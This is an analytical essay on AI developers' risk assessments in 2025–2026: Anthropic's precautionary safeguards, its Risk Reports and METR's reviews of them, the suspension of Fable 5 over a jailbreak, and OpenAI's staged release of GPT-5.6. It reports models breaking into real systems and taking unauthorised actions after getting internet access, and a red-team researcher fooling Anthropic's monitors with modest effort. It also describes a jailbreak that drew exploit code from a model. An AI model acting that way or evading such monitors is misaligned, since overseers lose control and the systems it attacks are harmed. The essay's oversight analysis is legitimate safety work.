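Anthropic followed the rule that if a test cannot rule out a danger, the developer should act as if the danger is present, and relax the safeguards later if further evidence shows they are unnecessary. This makes sense because adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary does much less harm than omitting them when they are needed. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, the safeguards blocked some biologists' requests and wasted some computing power, but if it was above, waiting for proof could have let attackers use well-known jailbreaks to get weapons advice. Having the safeguards in place also reduces the harm from a delayed test result.

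OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) bases the decision on a series of improvements that each looked minor. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and such improvements could together take a model across it.

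The test results were again mixed. ChatGPT agent remained below the experts' consensus score on questions about laboratory protocols and hands-on knowledge. On ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3. During some outside tests, the product apparently changed and began answering after one short step of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. With such uneven evidence, it would have been hard to justify waiting for certainty before applying stronger safeguards.

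Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the precautionary classification as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical analysis, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls it required at the High level, and that outsiders would have had little way to check. Three weeks later, OpenAI applied the same classification to its next major model, GPT-5, again without definitive evidence.

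### When no safeguard is ready

Anthropic could follow the rule in May because its teams had been building the ASL-3 safeguards since at least October 2024. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. If it had been unable to implement the safeguards immediately, its policy would have required it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which is much vaguer than requiring working classifiers on the day of release.

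Even with this preparation, the precaution was incomplete, because the threshold covered four kinds of weapons and the classifiers initially covered only biological ones. Anthropic did not run its own chemical-weapons tests and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. It was reasonable to start with biological weapons, which could cause the most deaths, but a company acting as though Opus 4 had crossed the whole threshold would have covered chemical weapons too.

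The rule gives less guidance about more serious dangers. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, but its policy did not yet describe the ASL-4 safeguards. If the tests had been inconclusive at that level, Anthropic would have had no specific safeguards to apply, and the consistent choice would have been to withhold the model. For cyberattacks, the policy set no threshold or required safeguards, and it allowed Anthropic to test the model after release.

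By February 2026, Anthropic was also finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model. The report was close to what Anthropic's policy required for a model over that threshold, which was a written argument that the risk was acceptable. Such an argument is useful to outsiders but, unlike a classifier, does not block a model's outputs.

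### Whether anyone settled the question

Anthropic set no deadline for deciding whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and with the safeguards running, it had little reason to hurry. If the model had proved to be below the threshold, Anthropic could have removed the classifiers, but it would probably have needed them again for a more capable successor.

Anthropic released that successor, Claude Opus 4.1, on August 5, 75 days after Opus 4. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* says the policy did not require new evaluations because the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, though the company ran some automated tests voluntarily. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic therefore relied on an assessment that had never reached a conclusion about this threshold. In a later system card, it listed its uplift trial and expert red teaming as tests for ASL-4, so it had moved on to testing for the next level.

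Anthropic appears never to have published a final answer for Opus 4, and its announcement still had no update in late November 2026. The question became easier to answer as later models improved, and by the time of Fable 5.1 the company had concluded that its model could give amateurs meaningful help.

The best evidence on models of Opus 4's generation comes from a laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus. All had internet access, and half could also use leading AI models, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

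This is mildly reassuring, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants could also choose among several companies' models, so the result is not specific to Opus 4. The researchers warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

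Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The danger from a model like Opus 4 therefore depends heavily on whether missing knowledge or missing laboratory skill holds amateurs back more. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it did not know which.

Hong and colleagues published their results 272 days after Anthropic released Opus 4, when the company was already selling Opus 4.6. The delay mattered less for Anthropic, which had classifiers in place, than for developers of open-weight models with similar abilities. Anthropic noted in its ASL-3 standard that users can probably remove a model's safeguards easily once they have its weights. A developer that plans to publish the weights therefore cannot rely on interim safeguards and needs the test results before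 release.

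## Anthropic's Risk Reports: assessing models already in use

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped writing its fullest risk assessments for individual models. It now publishes a Risk Report on its models as a group every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing anything. It still documents new models in system cards. Most of the models in a Risk Report are already in use by the time people read it, some of them only inside the company.

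### From a trigger to a calendar

Anthropic had changed its testing schedule before. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required it to repeat its tests every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. Anthropic reported that the delay had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. From October 2024, it had to conduct a comprehensive assessment when "effective compute" had increased fourfold or when six months of improvements made after a model's main training had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both increases it fourfold.

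That trigger was crude because it measured what went into a model rather than what the model could do. But Anthropic could calculate it, which left less room for argument about whether an assessment was due.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, contains no such trigger. Risk Reports are now due on a schedule, and Anthropic must produce an earlier analysis only if it judges a model significantly more capable or more dangerous than those it has already analysed. The company wants its Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months. It also argues that a developer can cover a broad group of models with one analysis instead of writing a new one for each release.

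At the same time, Anthropic dropped a more important promise, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In version 3, it separates the plans it expects to carry out alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it has a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research and is clearly ahead of every competitor. It also stopped listing in advance the safeguards that future models would need, because it found such lists too rigid.

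Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The flexibility matters most when a test is inconclusive. Version 3.4 has no general rule like the one that made Anthropic treat Claude Opus 4 as though it had crossed the weapons threshold, so an unclear result no longer triggers a fixed set of safeguards. Anthropic has promised to maintain the protections it gave Opus 4. For other dangers, it must now give readers its reasoning, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify that risk, and outsiders can criticise that argument.

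### The deadlines

| Occasion | What Anthropic promises | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Risk Report | A report on all released models and the riskier internal ones | Every 3–6 months |
| Coverage date | A complete account of models and safeguards up to that date | At most 30 days before publication |
| Release of a significantly more capable model | An analysis of that model's risks | At release |
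| Internal model with significantly greater risks | An analysis of that model's risks | 30 days after Anthropic determines that the risks are greater |
| Outside review | A request for public comments | 30 days after the reviewer receives the report |

Anthropic added the coverage date in version 3.4 so that its staff would not have to work very recent changes into a long report at short notice. This is sensible for a document of nearly 200 pages, but it means a newly released model can wait longer to appear in a Risk Report. If Anthropic releases a model the day after a coverage date, up to 30 days may pass before it publishes that report and another six months before it publishes the next one. The model could be on sale for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it, although it would have a system card from the start.

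For internal models, the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, which may be long after staff began using it. Anthropic set no deadline for deciding this. If it decides that the additional risk is not significant, it does not have to provide an analysis. However, its next regular report must always include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

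Anthropic asks outside reviewers to meet a deadline but does not require it. The company commits to sending them the report within a week of giving it to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. If the board received a report on the day of publication, a reviewer who met the deadline would respond at most 67 days after the coverage date. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would already have approved the report and decided what to do with the models. Anthropic hopes that the review will eventually be finished before the board sees the report.

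Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. Otherwise review is voluntary. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

### February 2026: a weak argument for a probably correct conclusion

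Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first in the series, and the most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6. One section dealt with automated research and development (R&D), the danger that AI could take over research in a field such as weapons or AI itself and make progress too fast to manage. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

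METR, which had already reviewed the separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, published its review of the Risk Report's R&D section on May 8, at least 69 days after Anthropic published the report. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing of the questions could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

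METR objected to the argument because it thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly accelerate AI research before it could fully automate that research. A better survey about full automation would not have addressed this objection.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. On the evidence in the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not carry out R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated R&D in any of them. People had been using Opus 4.6 for 92 days by then, so the delay improved the review. Such a delay does little to help anyone decide whether to release a model, because the evidence accumulated while the model was already in use.

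Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material, including an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found the support inadequate. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. It had done the same in March with its two reviews of the sabotage report. Publishing both is good practice because, if a developer corrects its report before the review comes out, readers who see only the second review won't learn how weak the first argument was.

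METR's review, the first outside review under the new system, did not cover Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its conclusion applied to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. In the system card for Mythos Preview, published on April 7, a month before the review, Anthropic called the model its most capable to date and described its results as a "striking leap".

Anthropic's promise to analyse significantly more capable models separately was meant for this situation, and the company published a risk report on Mythos Preview alone. It removed some passages from the public version but promised to show them to some outside reviewers and to an internal team that looks for weaknesses in its arguments. Anthropic took a different course with Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card came out on May 28. It ran tests under its policy and concluded that Opus 4.8 did not surpass its most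 capable model.

Claude Mythos 5 followed in June, and METR (2026) tested it quickly before launch. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough. Mythos 5 solved some that no other public model had solved in METR's tests. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about which information and measures of success to prioritise. METR had much less information for this test than for its reviews of the Risk Reports.

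### August 2026: out of date on arrival

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, with a coverage date of July 15. It used the full 30 days it had allowed itself in its July 8 policy revision.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after coverage date |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | Coverage date | 0 |
| July 24 | System card for Claude Opus 5 | 9 |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three cases of unauthorised access by its models | 15 |
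| August 4 | The UK AI Security Institute reports another incident | 20 |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the Risk Report | 30 |
| September 1 | Release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 48 |
| October 20 | METR reviews the misalignment section | 97 |
| November 5 | METR reviews the R&D section | 113 |

On the day the report appeared, Anthropic was already selling Opus 5, which the report left out because of its coverage date. Anthropic could still use information from after that date, and it did so for the incidents. It had run models without their cyber safeguards to test how well they could attack computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave the models internet access, and they broke into real systems. In the British test, the Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet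 access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic cited these incidents when it raised its misalignment rating to "low".

The incidents also weaken the argument that Anthropic's monitoring would have revealed a serious problem. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these tests. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it searched its old records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

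METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar judgment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

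A rating that depends on a model's limited ability may not last long, because it becomes harder to defend as models get stronger. Anthropic's own case has the same weakness. It begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without revealing it in their reasoning or actions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

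Between the coverage date and October 20, Anthropic released at least Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the September card for the two 5.1 models, Anthropic gave the same "low" rating for alignment risk and referred readers to the August report for the reasons. METR did not publish its review until seven weeks later. If METR had rejected the conclusion, Anthropic would have had to reconsider its rating for models that customers were already using.

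The October review was also less independent than the outside review described in Anthropic's policy. Under version 3.4, reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their terms earlier, and Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They described their work as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they expected different terms in future.

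METR had much better access for its review of the R&D section, and it disagreed with Anthropic on a point that matters for the policy. Anthropic considers its R&D threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and AI's own contribution to research is plausibly a major cause. Twice the normal rate means two years of normal progress in one year, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

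In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but it still considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

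METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small for either Anthropic or METR to measure, but it matters because crossing the R&D threshold is one of two conditions that together make a full outside review compulsory. Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed, so it was also deciding whether it had to submit to that review.

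The August report addressed the subject that METR had found missing in February. Anthropic now estimated how much AI was accelerating its research, as well as assessing whether a model could take over the research completely. METR could dispute a numerical estimate more easily than a general impression.

### Model 2

The August report also revealed a model that no customer could use, which Anthropic called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily to write software, generate AI training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic considered it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model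 2 and was not slowing its development work in general.

Model 2's lead over Anthropic's other models depends on the measure. On the company's general index of AI capability, it scored 1.5 points higher, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The second result is more relevant to the risk because staff were using Model 2 for this kind of work. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal tasks, or may have thought that releasing it would be dangerous or would help competitors.

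Anthropic staff relied on Model 2 although its pre-deployment assessments were incomplete. The company still concluded that its AI research had not doubled in speed but, as SiliconANGLE reported, wrote that it was "less confident" in this assessment. It did not withdraw the model from internal use.

When a model is used only inside the company, criminals cannot buy access to it and Anthropic can monitor everyone who uses it. But internal use increases the danger that the model will corrupt the company's own work. Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe includes hiding weaknesses in code, undermining safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. Model 2 was writing code and producing training data, so a hidden fault in it could have passed into its successors, including models that Anthropic sells.

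Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process that precedes internal deployment, and the company's policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions. Once staff are using a model, Anthropic reviews changes to its software, confines some of the model's work to isolated environments and uses classifiers to block certain actions. Automated systems also search records of the model's work for misbehaviour. Much of this monitoring is asynchronous, so it may find a harmful action only after the model has taken it. That delay is acceptable for a mistake that staff can undo, but detection would come too late if a model had copied itself to an outside computer.

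METR tested this monitoring earlier in 2026 by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks and act as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's progress report for June (METR, 2026). But the researcher had planned in private notes, and the monitors would have caught the plans almost immediately if they could have read them. A model does most of its planning in reasoning that Anthropic can monitor, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on the monitors covering all the model's work. In August, Anthropic disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

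Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Any organisation with enough money could have bought access to GPT-5.4 Pro and tested it, but nobody outside Anthropic could do that with Model 2. The model had no customers who could report strange behaviour, and because Anthropic did not plan to release it, there was no launch to prepare a system card for. The report was published a month after its coverage date, so staff had been using the model for at least a month before the public could read about it in any detail. To calculate the model's assessment latency, outsiders would also need to know when internal use began.

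Reviewers with access to confidential evidence cannot always share it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That concern is real, since a description of how to speed up AI research could spread the danger that METR was studying. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see how much was missing, though they still had to trust METR on the parts they could not read.

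This problem also arose at OpenAI, which began monitoring all its training runs only after an outside test. Anthropic's employees can provide another check. The company promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of them and to protect those who report violations of its policy. Until July, it had promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the promise because some information was too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company.

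### What a regular report can and cannot do

The best argument for a company-wide report comes from a failure Anthropic disclosed in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological-weapons classifiers Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 did not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably smaller than the number of conversations suggests. But someone who tested the classifiers on the public product would have found them working and missed the gap. To find it, Anthropic had to look at every route by which people reached its models.

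Anthropic did not find the gap in time for its first company-wide report, however, which it published in February while the classifiers were still off for contractors. A wider scope gives a company a chance to find such problems, but the company still has to check that each safeguard is running where it should be. METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated R&D, so they did not test this part of it.

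A regular report can also cover dangers that arise without a release. Model 2 could affect Anthropic's research without being released, so an assessment done only at release would have missed it. For this reason, METR considers periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than assessment of one model at its public release. Anthropic's models also share many safeguards, monitoring systems and staff procedures, and one careful account of these is more useful than repeating a slightly different version in every system card. Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described in the previous report, which helps readers compare one report with the next.

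Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much information it could have withheld. He still thought a coverage date one month in the past was "quite a while" at the current speed of AI development. He also thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust should use its power to request an outside review, which it had not done for the August report.

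The delay does less harm to the parts of a report that cover things that change slowly. An account of how Anthropic reviews software changes may remain accurate for half a year, but an estimate of what its best model can do may be wrong within weeks. To solve this, the company has to combine the report with a short, current statement for each new model that identifies which earlier conclusions still hold. Writing the long report faster would not be enough. System cards can do this for released models. For internal models, Anthropic has to provide such a statement only after it has decided that the risk is significantly greater.

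Anthropic also sets its own deadlines and can change them. It must publish each change to the policy and obtain the board's approval, and it commissions an outside check of its compliance with the main procedures about once a year. These restraints are useful, but the outside checkers judge Anthropic against whatever rules it has adopted. In the July revision, a week before the coverage date, Anthropic also clarified the R&D threshold. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly accelerated research but other causes slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. It argued that progress would then have no clear reason to speed up further. This reading of the threshold's purpose is defensible, but Anthropic adopted it shortly before using the threshold to judge Model 2.

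## Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra: suspended, staged and cancelled releases

In June 2026 the US government overrode a decision that Anthropic's policy leaves to the company, and Anthropic's strongest public model went offline three days after its release. By the end of November, OpenAI had staggered one release and cancelled another, and Anthropic had paused a release of its own. In each case someone had incomplete or worrying evidence about a model and chose to restrict it.

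### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Only selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

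Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. The next day, at President Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Dario Amodei and then sent Anthropic a letter. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes a second call that night. Amodei had realised he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick told him this was the goal.

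The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept using them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened before the letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic also maintained that the government had explicitly approved the launch. An administration official complained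 that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. This is true, and Anthropic had acknowledged the risk at launch, but every developer that sells a model with safeguards probably also knows that it could be jailbroken.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company of a new licence requirement that takes effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations allow a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

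Both grounds hold only if letting someone use a model counts as an export. This is doubtful, because the model's weights stay on the company's servers and the user only receives answers over the internet. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department itself advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it.

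Harvard Law Review's blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply available to the government, which is that access might amount to handing over the technology because a foreign company can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this weak because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible, since dangerous outputs might themselves count as controlled technology. But he thought a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed.

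Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later.

The department sent the letter quickly, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the department gave no specific details of its concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order because such letters do not require it. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm Jassy's role and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

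### What ended the suspension

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. The federal testing centre CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the first changes insufficient, according to a US official quoted by Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the heads of the agencies involved gradually gave their approval.

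Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use it, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It was the version with fewer safeguards, but the government knew who these users were, and many of them defended important computer systems. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein had warned that a ban on them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

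The government lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw Lutnick's letter, which said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

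The suspension abruptly interrupted access for customers, some of whom had built Fable 5 into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that products set to adopt the newest model automatically were especially exposed. Companies could keep a service running by switching to Claude Opus 4.8, but they might first have to check that it met their promises to customers and the rules of their industry.

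The restored product was also less convenient, because the new classifier stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and passed them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's filters had already been deliberately broad at launch, and legitimate users would face the added inconvenience until Anthropic could make the classifier more precise.

### Whether a jailbreak can be fixed

Anthropic argued that the reported flaw was minor. It gave the same task to less capable models and found several could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter's organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, also said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic. But Sacks described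 the jailbreak as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon".

Comparing Fable 5 with other models leaves open what the government should have done. If GPT-5.5 can do the same thing, suspending Fable 5 alone does little to stop attackers. But the comparison could equally support asking every developer to block the behaviour, since no company would have to fix a weakness if each could excuse it by pointing to its competitors.

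Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, raised a more basic objection to the demand for a fix, saying that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, called the government's condition impossible to meet. A programmer has to find a flaw to repair it, and an attacker can use the same knowledge to break in. He thought Anthropic could either stop trying to block such requests or remove much of the model's ability to write code.

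Even so, he put the chance of the suspension ending by July 1, the day Fable 5 returned, at slightly under 50%. He was mostly right about the trade-off. Anthropic blocked the specific technique Amazon had reported, which caused more false alarms. It did not make the model immune to jailbreaks, which it thinks is probably impossible for any AI model.

"Fix the jailbreak" can therefore mean that a model must resist every jailbreak or that the developer must block a known technique. Under the first standard, no suspension could ever end, and Anthropic had reason to warn that such a standard would stop all new releases. Compliance with the second can be tested, but a high blocking rate may still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).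 Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic wrote that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker. Still, a high blocking rate protects much better when the company also watches for people who keep trying, which is partly why Anthropic had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four criteria:

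- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how much effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these. A government could use such a scale to decide when to suspend a model and when to restore it. The scale's obvious weakness is that developers are writing it and would often score their own products. Someone else would have to do the scoring for the scores to be very persuasive in a dispute like this one.

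A reasonable order would have named the behaviour Anthropic had to block, the success rate it had to reach, the body that would test its changes and a date for reviewing the decision. CAISI and the NSA did test the changes, but Anthropic and its customers had no standard they could see in advance, so they could not know whether the models would be back in a week or a year. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be a better attitude from the company, which no laboratory test can establish.

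### GPT-5.6: one customer at a time

While Fable 5 was offline, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next family of models. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the request on June 24. The government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview. The request came out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, and was made because of cybersecurity concerns.

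OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 preview on June 26 with what it called a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It opened the model to the public on July 9.

No law required OpenAI to do this. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose the first users. But OpenAI had good reason to agree. The request reached it within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, and Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

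Staged access reduces risk mainly by limiting how many people can misuse a model. Suppose one user in 100,000 is willing and able to launch a serious cyberattack with it. A random group of 5,000 users has about a 5% chance of including at least one such person, while a group of a million almost certainly includes several. Real partners are not chosen at random, so vetting them should lower the risk further. The developer can also monitor a small group closely and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Staged access also gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

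The checks can fail. Before the dispute over Fable 5, the White House said that Anthropic had given an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had revoked its access. A staged release makes such a mistake easier to correct, but the customer keeps whatever it has already learned or copied.

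The developer also learns less about some dangers from a small group. Trusted partners can show how a model behaves in real work, but they do not behave like criminals, and there may be too few of them to reveal rare failures. The developer learns more from a preview if it asks some partners to attack the safeguards.

On the first day of the preview, OpenAI published a system card that rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement. It promised to keep testing the models while the partners used them. Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reports that at the July launch OpenAI described its safeguards as the most robust it had used and its safety evaluations as the most extensive, and said that the models did not reach the Critical level in biology or cybersecurity. None of these statements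 mentions a flaw that the partners found or a safeguard that OpenAI changed as a result, so it is unclear from them whether the preview made the release safer or only delayed it.

The launch included an "ultra" setting, which runs several agents on a task in parallel. As with GPT-5.4 Pro, extra computing can bring out abilities that the ordinary version does not show, so a preview supports a wider release only if the partners used settings as strong as those that go on sale. The preview addressed the government's main worry but left gaps in the assessment, such as the missing rating for loss of control.

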